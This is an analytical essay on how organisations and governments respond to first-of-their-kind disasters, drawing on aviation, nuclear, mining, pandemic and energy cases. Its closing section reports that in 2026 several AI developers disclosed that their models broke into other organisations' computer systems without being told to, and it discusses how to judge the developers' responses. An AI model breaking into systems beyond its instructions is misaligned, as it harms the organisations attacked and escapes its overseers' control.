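In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea within 13 minutes of leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed 133 days later, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. That crash killed 157 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down.

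The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the planes keep flying after the first crash. Within days it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the malfunction, and Boeing worked on a change to the MCAS software. In early December the FAA completed an internal risk analysis, which was not published for a year. It projected that if nobody changed MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which Good Morning America gives as about 45 years.

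After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA's own analysis predicted more crashes, so the agency was not treating the first as a one-off. It judged the risk tolerable for a short period while Boeing prepared a permanent fix, which can be a reasonable way to manage a known fault. In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency says it used the analysis to confirm its decision to issue a directive. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, later told Congress that officials had thought the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America.

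Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in 133 days would be about 11 per cent. Under the projection, the chance was lower for the winter of 2018–19, because far fewer planes were flying then than the FAA expected in later years.

The weak point in the FAA's projection of 15 more Max crashes was an assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds despite all the alarms. If crashes are proportional to the share of crews who fail, and 10 crews in 100 fail instead of 1, the projection rises from 15 to about 150.

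There was already some evidence against the assumption. The day before the Jakarta crash, a different crew had the same malfunction on the same plane and landed safely, so one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had failed. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2 per cent. Neither crew had seen the FAA's directive, so officials could argue that later crews should do better. But the directive did not name MCAS, and the House Transportation Committee devoted a section of its final report to that omission.

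Peter DeFazio, who chaired that committee, said the FAA "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public". He said this after the second crash, when the decision was bound to look worse than it had in December. Even so, the FAA could have seen at the time how much its temporary measure depended on the crews' reactions. The measure had to work for as long as it was in place, and it relied on crews responding almost perfectly in an emergency.

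### Who benefits from a local explanation

Blaming a local fault can save a great deal of money. A fault that costs $2 million to repair at one plant costs $100 million to repair if 50 plants share it. A regulator that finds a fault in a whole class of aircraft may have to ground all of them.

Legal liability can encourage organisations to explain a disaster as a special case. Downer cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argues that institutions exploit the vagueness of the term "operator error" to limit their liability for accidents. However, liability can also favour general explanations. An airline facing claims from bereaved families may prefer to blame the manufacturer's design rather than its own pilots, even though a design fault would affect every plane of that type.

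Officials also worry about reputation. The Ferret reports that the British government's business department emailed nuclear companies two days after the Fukushima disaster. In an internal email that Downer quotes, a civil servant wrote that the government needed to show that events in Japan were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor".

Regulators also have a reason to treat a disaster as a special case, since a general fault may mean they should not have approved the design. They may also fear that preparing for a disaster will suggest that one is likely. Japan's trade minister told an inquiry in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had rejected global standards for disaster response because it feared adopting them would undermine public trust.

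A local explanation can be true even when the people giving it have these motives. In another paper on Fukushima, Downer argues that it is often more useful to recognise how ambiguous complex technical claims are than to accuse people of deception. People with an interest in a local explanation can honestly find it the most convincing one available, which is a good reason to have it checked by people who would lose nothing if it were rejected.

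### Telling a sound distinction from an evasive one

Many accidents have local causes, and nobody could run a factory if every fault at one site required changes at all the others. Downer gives the example of an amateur scientist who finds that water boils at 98 degrees. The thermometer is far more likely to be faulty than the textbooks are to be wrong. Engineers are likewise sometimes right to keep their theory after one bad result.

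To test whether a difference matters, managers can list the steps of the accident, ask which one could not happen at their own site, and then check that step. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power when its cooling water turned to steam. In most Western reactors, losing water in this way tends to reduce the power. An engineer could have identified the step that this difference would block even before the 1986 accident. The difference was a good reason not to expect the same kind of power surge in the West, but it did not rule out operators disabling safety systems or a meltdown starting in some other way.

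The claim that Fukushima was a peculiarly Japanese accident does much worse on this test. The loss of emergency generators was a crucial step in the accident, and the American regulator found in a review that it had also underrated threats to generators. Different regulatory habits might still have made the accident less likely in the United States, but anyone who argues this would have to show how those habits protected the generators.

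It also matters whether people drew the distinction before the accident. If the nuclear industry counted years of safe operation in Japan as evidence that reactors are safe, it cannot fairly drop Japan from the record after a meltdown. If ten plants have each run for 100 years and one has had an accident, the record is one accident in 1,000 plant-years. Leaving out that plant gives none in 900. Anyone who leaves out each plant after it fails will always get a perfect record, however dangerous the plants are.

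A sound distinction should also yield a testable prediction. The workers who blamed the other shift's skills could have watched both shifts do the same maintenance. FAA officials who expected 99 crews in 100 to cope could have put ordinary crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. An AI company that blames an incident on a misconfigured test could check whether its system behaves the same way when the configuration is correct. These checks cost far less than grounding a fleet or rebuilding a plant, so expense is seldom a good reason to skip them.

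## When do organisations learn from a single rare disaster?

An organisation that takes a rare accident seriously can learn a great deal about how such accidents happen, even though one case is weak evidence of how often they happen. After Three Mile Island, for example, investigators learned that a valve had stuck, that a misleading indicator had confused the operators and that the operators' training had been wrong. Every other plant could then check for the same problems.

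### Getting more out of one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how organisations learn from rare events. Organisations can experience an event more fully by examining several aspects of it in detail. They can also simulate experience by working out what would have happened if some detail had been different.

A detailed investigation of one accident can reveal a wider problem. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, describes a chemical plant fire that began in a heater after operators changed the pattern in which they fired its tubes, which moved the hottest spots away from the instruments meant to detect danger. The maintenance department had also changed how it cleaned residue out of the tubes, without ever checking that the new method worked. Fixing these two problems would have prevented the same fire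 from recurring, but the investigators also concluded that staff were changing things without asking about side effects. The plant introduced a procedure for reviewing such changes, which would apply equally to a change in a pump or a valve.

The organisation could learn more by imagining variants of the fire. For example, it could ask whether there would still have been a fire if the tubes had been dirty but the operators had not changed the firing pattern. If so, other plants with dirty tubes are in danger even if they fire their heaters in the usual way.

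People may agree on the wrong lesson from a disaster. March and colleagues point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and that these aims can conflict. A plant can't act while its departments are still arguing about the cause. But "the operator was careless" may win general agreement because it is simple and requires nothing of the other departments. March and colleagues do not claim that the methods they observed reliably lead to agreement, valid knowledge or better performance.

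In *Learning From Organizational Experience*, Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002) describe an accident investigation that drew a correct but narrow lesson. A worker at a nuclear plant climbed onto the roof of a shed to change light bulbs and fell 10 feet when a panel gave way. The investigators noted that a senior colleague had presented the awkward job as something the others would love, and that the workers may have had a habit of taking risks. Yet they attributed the fall to a failure to follow the rules for working at height, and mostly recommended reminders, guidelines and counselling. Better use of harnesses would protect the next person on a roof, but would do little for someone whose colleagues present a different dangerous job as a challenge.

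### Coal mines, rockets and medicines

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) tested whether American coal mines became safer after a fatal accident, using federal records from 1983 to 2006 that covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. It measured learning by the chance of a later fatal accident. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety* reported these main results:

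| Event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | Down about 85% | Two years, then a return to normal by about the fifth year |
| Minor accident at the same mine | Down 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another mine | Down 2.5–3% | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |

The 85 per cent fall suggests that managers did not dismiss these accidents as flukes. Madsen had expected mines to learn, but he was surprised by how quickly they forgot. He could not determine the reasons from his data. He thinks people may forget how dangerous the work is because an average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, and a death may remind them to follow procedures they already have.

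The 85 per cent figure may rest on few accidents. At the average rate, a mine has a 0.8 per cent chance of a fatal accident in any two years. After 938 accidents, one would expect seven or eight repeats within two years if mines learned nothing, and about one if the risk fell by 85 per cent. The real numbers are probably higher, because mines that have fatal accidents are likely to be larger or more dangerous than average. Some mines may also have had fewer accidents afterwards only because they closed or produced less coal.

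The effect on other mines looks small but, if real, would save more lives than the effect at a single mine. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a fall of 2.5 to 3 per cent is about one fewer each year. An 85 per cent fall at one average mine would prevent one accident about every 300 years. But a fatal accident happened somewhere in the country about every nine days, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. Madsen attributes the later strengthening of the effect to tighter regulation, so part of it reflects what the government learned.

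Failures are more frequent in rocket launches. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, related the outcome of each orbital launch to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much organisations learned.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, offer a reason why even a large organisation with good records might become less careful again after a disaster. They developed their theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. A serious error makes a firm concentrate on safety, which takes attention away from efficiency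 and innovation. As the effect of the error weakens, the firm turns back to those aims and makes new errors. This can happen even while everyone who remembers the first error still works there.

### Problems with the statistics

Some of the evidence that organisations learn from failure may be an artefact of the method researchers used. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) examines the common practice of predicting each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. Its examples include Madsen and Desai's launch study but not Madsen's study of mines.

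Suppose a rocket has a fixed 10 per cent chance of failing on each launch, and nobody learns anything. An analyst groups the launches by how many failures came before them. Each group is then a run of successes that ends in a failure. Because the failure always comes last, an analyst using a statistical model can conclude that successes make the next failure more likely and that failures make it less likely, although the risk never changed.

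Bennett and Snyder confirmed this with simulated data that contained no learning. They also found that the usual significance tests are unreliable with running totals. When there is no effect, these tests should give a significant result about 1 time in 20, but in the simulations they did so about half the time or more.

They then studied American liver transplants. When they assigned deaths to patients at random, the standard method found about twice as much learning as with the real deaths. With a better method that used only the most recent operations, they found little sign of learning in over 111,000 transplants. If one patient died within a day, the next patient at that centre was slightly more likely to die. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

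This result is hard to apply to disasters. A transplant patient may die because he was already very ill, which leaves the surgeons little to learn. Bennett and Snyder looked back over at most ten operations, or about three months at an average centre, and a hospital might take longer to change its procedures. They also accept that researchers' adjustments may have reduced the problem in earlier studies. Their criticism weakens the launch study considerably, but it does not show that launch organisations failed to learn.

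Studies of this kind can also mistake survival for learning. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), a press release on the launch study, claims that organisations that fail spectacularly often flourish in the long run. But this can only be true of organisations that survive the failure. Suppose ten companies each launch the same number of rockets, and five lose 10 per cent of theirs while the other five lose 30 per cent. If the worse five close, the industry's failure rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, even though no company has improved.

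Most of these accidents were also not the first of their kind. Miners had been dying in American coal mines for generations, so the industry was familiar with fatal accidents even when a mine was having its first. Madsen's results are therefore good evidence that people respond when a known danger causes an accident at their own workplace, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a danger nobody has met before, for which there may be no neglected procedures to go back to.

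### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island comes closer to a first-of-its-kind disaster. Reactor cores had melted before, but never at a large American power station. In March 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to Carroll, the control-room indicator showed the position of the valve's switch, not the valve itself, and the operators had learned in training to avoid putting too much water in the reactor. The core overheated, and the accident destroyed a unit worth a billion dollars.

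Before the accident at Three Mile Island, similar incidents had happened at other plants, the same equipment had repeatedly given trouble at Three Mile Island itself, and engineers had criticised the training. Nobody had passed these warnings on to the people who needed them. The utility's president, Herman Dieckamp, later blamed "the inadequacies of that experience feedback loop".

A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the Three Mile Island accident, and the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to spread lessons between plants and have operators inspect and criticise one another. By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

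The inspections mattered because engineers find it hard to learn from a written report alone. Carroll explains that a lesson from one plant often depends on local details, so a database entry usually names someone to call. Engineers then visit the plant, invite its staff to their own, or swap jobs temporarily. He describes withdrawal from such contacts as an early sign of trouble, citing Millstone, a Connecticut plant that withdrew in the 1980s after the cost of a third reactor strained its finances.

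The utilities accepted inspection by their rivals partly out of self-interest. Carroll notes that they also wanted to forestall further regulation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that the industry depends completely on government permission to operate. If one careless company had another meltdown, the government might shut down everyone's reactors. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this position. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people for the book, and he credits INPO with transforming an industry whose earlier safety practices he found appalling.

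They also shared financial liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* puts the amount available at $560 million before the reforms that followed Three Mile Island and $9.3 billion about two decades after them. The later amount is about $90 million for each of 104 reactors. Congress raised the amount after INPO was founded, so the increase cannot explain why the utilities founded it, but it gave each of them a good reason to care how the others ran their plants.

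*Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports that INPO's head, James Ellis, claimed the plants had improved in "essentially every measure of safety and reliability". He had an obvious interest in saying so, although Rees also judged the system a success. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Even at 3 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, the upper bound in the WASH-1400 study, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of none in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then.

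Government inspectors and new safety rules also changed the plants after 1979, so any improvement was not due to INPO alone. Critics thought the regulator had handed over too much of its work. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a campaign group, quotes a manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

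The industry's learning was also uneven. It had worked hard to prevent another Three Mile Island, but much less hard on preparing for an accident it failed to prevent. Carroll describes an industry that kept having to "learn, forget, and relearn" that it could not anticipate every problem. The meltdown preparations Downer examined fit this description, because American operators still treated training for severe accidents as voluntary in 2011.

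### Conditions that favour learning

The nuclear industry had shared liability, an independent investigation, a system for reporting small problems and a permanent staff to pass on lessons. It had all of these at once, so its history cannot show which mattered most. Other industries provide some clues.

Offshore oil companies had weaker reasons to watch one another. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission found that nobody had told its crew about similar near misses on other rigs, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission suggested the oil industry set up a body like the nuclear industry's INPO. But World Nuclear News points out that the oil industry has many more companies and projects, uses more varied technology, and worries about giving away trade secrets. A company that expects to gain customers from a rival's accident also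 has less reason to help prevent it. Shared liability can give it more reason to help, if each company's share is large enough to matter.

Even companies that share a risk may pay attention to each other's accidents only when their own results are bad. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied American railways and found that companies learned mainly from their own accidents when performing about as well as they expected. After disappointing results, companies turned to others' accidents, according to *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*. This would help explain why staff at a well-run factory could dismiss a fire overseas, a habit Cook and Woods call distancing through differencing. Bennett and Snyder's criticism applies to the railway study too, so the finding needs confirmation.

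Independent investigators can report causes that managers would prefer to leave out. Carroll found that investigation teams inside nuclear plants wanted to dig for causes, while the managers they reported to wanted fixes that would quickly restore control. Managers sometimes weakened the teams' recommendations or rejected them because of the cost. After the Columbia disaster, by contrast, an outside board reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. But outsiders cannot make managers understand the findings. The chemical company that investigated the heater fire addressed this by having its team present the facts and causes without recommendations, so that managers had to work out the solutions themselves.

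Investigators also learn more when people are not afraid to talk to them. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported as a result. Madsen recommends that investigators of mine accidents concentrate more on what happened and less on whom to punish.

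Reports of near misses and minor faults give an organisation more cases to study than its disasters do. Carroll writes that a typical nuclear plant records more than 2,000 problems a year, and that staff would have ignored 90 per cent of these a decade earlier. But at five or six a day, most will get a quick repair and no deeper analysis. In the mines Madsen studied, a minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7 per cent, and only for a year, which suggests that the mines learned little from their minor accidents. Robin Dillon and her colleagues found in experiments that a near miss can even reassure people, so somebody has to explain why it was a warning.

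An organisation also has to retain the lessons after the people who learned them leave. Annual staff turnover in American mining was 37 per cent. If every worker is equally likely to leave, only about 40 per cent of those present at an accident remain after two years and 10 per cent after five, roughly the period over which Madsen's effect disappeared. New recruits probably leave sooner than veterans, so the actual shares would be higher. Even so, a mine that relies on its workers' memories will lose much of what it learned within a few years.

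One remedy is to make remembering somebody's job. In Britain, a railway safety body employed Greg Morse as an "operational feedback specialist", and he summarised the Deepwater Horizon findings for the rail industry. Few train drivers would otherwise have had reason to read about the disaster. In *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse asked how well the railways' own risk management would anticipate a major shock. But such staff also need influence, as NASA had a new safety office after Challenger and still lost Columbia.

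## Why do governments neglect some novel disasters and overreact to others?

A government can make a whole industry prepare for a disaster, which no single company can do, but its politicians also have to win elections. Voters notice a relief cheque after a flood more easily than they notice that a levee prevented one. The politician who funded the levee may also have left office by the time it stops a flood.

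### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief and for disaster preparedness. They combined records of federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the country's roughly 3,100 counties. Relief included payments such as compensation for ruined crops. Preparedness included flood control, hurricane planning and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings.

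Disaster relief won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Counties with more damage received more relief, but not significantly more money for preparedness.

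They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 in damage. They found that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by 0.105 per cent. One per cent of the spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105 per cent of the damage was about $49 million, so each extra dollar saved a little over $7 in that term. The savings continue in later terms but shrink as levees and other defences wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. Adding up the discounted savings gives about $15.

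The $15 figure is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.105 per cent allows for a total saving of between about $3 and about $27. It is also an average, and if governments build the most useful defences first, the next dollar will save less than the average. Even so, a saving of $3 for every dollar spent would be a good return.

Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters ignored preparedness. Confusion over which president deserved the credit is an unlikely explanation, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Nor did they reward larger projects, which should have been easier to notice. Relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether people would reward a government that paid to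 raise their own house above the flood line.

Most of these hazards were familiar, so the study cannot show that governments dismiss new ones, and one of its figures suggests they do not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government greatly increased grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Total preparedness spending doubled, from $1.75 per person before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. Excluding those grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. The government moved money towards the danger that had just surprised the country and away from floods and earthquakes, which had not become rarer.

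### From attention to policy

A shocking event gives politicians a reason to act, but they still have to decide what to do. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that put a problem on the political agenda. His article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) uses natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples. Most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but what happened next depended on the kind of event and on how the groups in that field were organised. Groups often try to widen the argument or contain it. After an oil tanker runs aground, for example, environmental campaigners may present the spill as a problem with the whole industry, while the company presents it as one captain's mistake.

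Public attention alone achieves little because it is brief and legislation is slow. Somebody has to attend hearings and argue over the budget for years after the reporters leave, and flood victims who are rebuilding their homes seldom have the time. An organised group, such as a trade association or a body of specialists, can do this work. A ready policy also helps, because officials who need two years to design one may finish after the public has lost interest. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes policy entrepreneurs, people who use the story of an event to argue for changes that would prevent another. They can start at once if they already know which changes they want.

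Hurricane Katrina made California's voters care about a flood risk that engineers had already described. In January 2005 the state's water department published a report on the danger of floods, and experts called the weak levees of the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. It revealed nothing new about California's levees, but the next year 64 per cent of voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, and the official argument for the measure cited the hurricane. Healy and Malhotra note that the measure won easily in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect.

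In New Orleans, concern about flood protection seems to have faded quickly after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named flood protection as the top concern. Concern probably fell less than these figures suggest, because the two surveys asked different questions and engineers had done some of the repairs in between. After an earlier disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began to improve the levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

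A government may do very little about a first-of-its-kind incident, even when the public is thoroughly alarmed. There are probably few specialists in the danger, no association of earlier victims and no draft law ready. The exception is a new event that resembles something an existing group already opposes, since that group can supply both pressure for action and a plan.

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

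The virus that caused COVID-19 was new, but governments had known for decades that a pandemic could happen. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned of "a cycle of panic and neglect". The economist and journalist Tim Harford describes the cycle in his 2020 essay *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*. SARS in 2003, two dangerous kinds of influenza, Ebola and MERS each caused brief alarm. Work on coronavirus vaccines increased after SARS, but interest waned after 2004.

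In 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, announced a state-funded stockpile for pandemics that would include 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 portable ventilators and equipment for 21,000 extra hospital beds. His successor, Jerry Brown, cut the funding after a severe recession, and by 2020 the stockpile was gone. Brown could have made this decision even if he expected another pandemic, because a stockpile costs money every year and goes unused in most years.

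Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 in Exercise Cygnus. Ian Boyd, then a government scientific adviser, wrote afterwards that officials had learned what would help but did not necessarily do it. Many departments had judged the remedy too strong for people to accept. This neglect did not come from judging a pandemic to be a one-off, since governments do not usually rehearse for something they think will never happen. Some of the plan would also have been wrong for COVID-19. Influenza is dangerous to young children, for instance, while COVID-19 was mostly mild in them. But both diseases call for masks and gowns, so the difference does not excuse the shortages of that equipment.

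COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments have since done more than they did after SARS. In 2022 they set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. It raised about $2 billion in its first years, but the WHO and the World Bank had estimated that those countries needed about $10.5 billion more from abroad every year. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, the WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement. They left the most disputed part, how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, to an annex. No country could sign the agreement until the member states had settled that annex.

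The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Two of the main COVID-19 vaccines use the same technology. In January 2026 the country left the WHO. The health secretary argued that mRNA vaccines did not work well enough against respiratory viruses, and the president cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 in his order to leave. People remembered the pandemic well, but many remembered the response as the harm. A disaster can therefore weaken preparation for the next one if the response to it causes enough hardship and division.

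### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a much smaller outbreak and learned more from it. In 2015 a traveller brought in MERS, a coronavirus disease that had until then spread mainly in the Middle East. It infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. According to Hertwig and Wulff, officials were secretive, unprepared and poor at controlling infection, and their blunders caused panic. The government later changed the law so that it could quickly approve new tests in an emergency and trace infected people through phone and bank-card records.

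When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, South Korea responded forcefully before most other countries had acted. Hertwig and Wulff quote a newspaper that attributed the country's success partly to "a constant fear of failure", and report that many observers credited its experience with MERS. MERS had killed people in South Korea's own hospitals, unlike the North Korean missile tests, which South Koreans mostly ignore.

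For the rest of the world, MERS was a near miss, and Harford reports that earlier near misses had left people thinking the authorities had the problem under control. South Koreans had little reason to think so in 2015, because the failure was public, happened at home, and was the fault of a government that voters could punish. The timing also helped, because COVID-19 came less than five years later, before a new law could go unenforced or a new budget become an easy target for cuts. Singapore, which Harford describes as well prepared, had first-hand experience of SARS. However, these are only two countries, and both also had capable health systems, so their experience of MERS and SARS cannot fully explain how well prepared they were.

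### The Texas freezes

Texas had repeated warnings that cold weather could disable its power stations. In February 2011 a cold spell froze equipment at power stations, and the operator of the state's grid had to cut off about 3 million customers in rotation. Federal regulators reported that August that many power companies had not protected their plants properly. They noted that the same thing had happened in December 1989 and that many plant owners had not followed the recommendations made then. They recommended insulation, heating for exposed pipes and regular winter inspections. Texas asked power companies to report on their plans for cold weather but did not require them to winterise their plants.

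In February 2021 a longer and more widespread freeze shut down power stations and gas supplies in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. The hazard was already known, so novelty alone cannot explain the neglect. Kousky and her co-authors conjecture that people react too little to risks they already know. This fits the Texas case better than the idea that governments dismiss first events.

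Incentives explain more of the neglect. A plant owner who insulates pipes pays the full cost, but customers bear most of the harm if the plant fails in a freeze. The owner of a failed plant also loses the chance to sell power at very high prices, which is some reason to insulate, but such freezes come perhaps once a decade. In 2011 most customers who lost power were without it for only hours, so few politicians had reason to fight the industry over the outages.

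Within four months of the 2021 disaster, the legislature required generators and some gas facilities to prepare for winter. The engineering advice had hardly changed in ten years, but now there were hundreds of deaths and some obvious people to blame. All three of the state's utility commissioners resigned, as did several directors of the grid operator.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan had 54 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 none was producing power. This required no vote in parliament, because Japanese reactors must stop regularly for inspection and the authorities did not let them restart after the accident. Power companies instead burned more imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more.

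In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. They used monthly records for 2007 to 2014 from 21 cities with a combined 28 per cent of Japan's population. Prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used very little. The government regulated these prices, so the increases reflected generation costs, not a sudden rise in demand. The researchers could therefore compare deaths in cold months when electricity was expensive with deaths in similarly cold months when it was cheaper.

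Most Japanese homes depend on electricity for heating, and households used less of it one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter. Deaths in very cold weather went up. The researchers estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded the same way. They compare this with a projection of 130 deaths from radiation. Their research brief, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, also gives an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

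Closing the other reactors could only prevent a future meltdown, so the shutdown should be judged by the deaths it could be expected to prevent, not by the death toll of the accident. If all 54 reactors had run for four years, they would have added 216 reactor-years. At Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's highest estimate of the rate after Fukushima, 0.00195 meltdowns per reactor-year, about 0.42 meltdowns would be expected in that time. For the shutdown to have saved lives on balance, a meltdown would have had to kill more than 10,000 people, about eight times as many as Fukushima and its evacuation. At the constant rate estimated from the accident record alone, it would have had to kill more than 30,000.

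Judged by deaths alone, Japan's nuclear shutdown looks like an overreaction. But tens of thousands of people around Fukushima also lost their homes, and a country might reasonably give up a great deal to prevent that. Japan also had a middle option, which was to reopen the safest reactors first.

The estimate of 4,500 deaths has weaknesses too. Each region had only one or two large price increases, so the researchers had few events to study. Electricity prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so the shutdown cannot have caused the whole increase elsewhere. The estimate also leaves out any deaths caused by smoke from the extra coal and oil, and counting them would raise the shutdown's toll.

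*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) gives a different account of how people died. It examined the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set different targets in different regions, and found that they increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Incentives other than price could explain most of the fall in consumption. Neidell and colleagues, by contrast, found that heat had only a small effect. Both accounts could be right if high prices discouraged heating and the campaigns discouraged cooling, but the price rises and the campaigns overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. If the campaigns did most of the harm, the government could have kept the reactors closed and still saved many lives by telling elderly people to leave the air conditioning on.

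### Costs, culprits and ready policies

Power companies in Texas knew what insulation would cost them and could object to it. In Japan, households paid for the shutdown through their electricity bills, and no family could know that energy policy had caused a relative's death in winter. A government will find it easier to overreact when the people harmed are scattered and cannot trace their loss to the decision, and easier to neglect a danger when preparation has a clear price and an organised group has to pay it.

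When someone is visibly to blame for a disaster, an angry public has something to demand. At Fukushima, the operator had ignored warnings and the regulator had let it do so. In South Korea, the government had kept secrets. After a cold front or a virus outbreak, there is nobody to dismiss, at least until people start asking who failed to prepare. The attacks of 11 September had the clearest culprits of these cases and led to security measures that every air passenger could see.

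A policy drafted in advance speeds up a response but does not guarantee one. Texas had detailed recommendations in 2011 and mostly failed to act on them for ten years. Germany responded to the Fukushima accident within days, partly because its politicians had been arguing about closing reactors for years. A 2002 law had set out a gradual closure, which Angela Merkel's government had postponed a few months before the accident. She then ordered the oldest reactors shut down, and by the summer parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022.

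These cases are few, and they are well known partly because their outcomes were so striking, so they cannot show how much each condition matters. It is also easier to identify a culprit after a government has acted against one. Still, the cases suggest that the politics around an event influences governments more than its novelty does. They also suggest that a fast response can fit the danger poorly because the policy that is ready on the day of a disaster is one that somebody already wanted, often for other reasons. Germany's opponents of nuclear power had wanted the reactors closed long before a tsunami struck Japan, and no German reactor stood on a coast where such a wave was likely.

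## Have AI developers treated their first serious incidents as one-offs?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. Each company could treat what had happened as a fault in one test or as a sign of a danger that would recur in other tests with other models.

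A company's public statement is weak evidence of what its managers believe, because words are cheap and lawyers may have chosen them. Its conduct is better evidence. An outsider can check whether a developer:

- blamed a fault peculiar to one test or system
- searched its records for further cases
- accepted costly precautions
- kept those precautions once attention fell.

A search for similar incidents suggests that a developer doesn't see the first as a one-off, because managers who did would have little reason to pay people to look for others. Expensive precautions show preparation for another incident, though a developer may also take them to satisfy a regulator. Outsiders learn least when a developer blames a local fault, because some faults really are local.

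### The attack on Hugging Face

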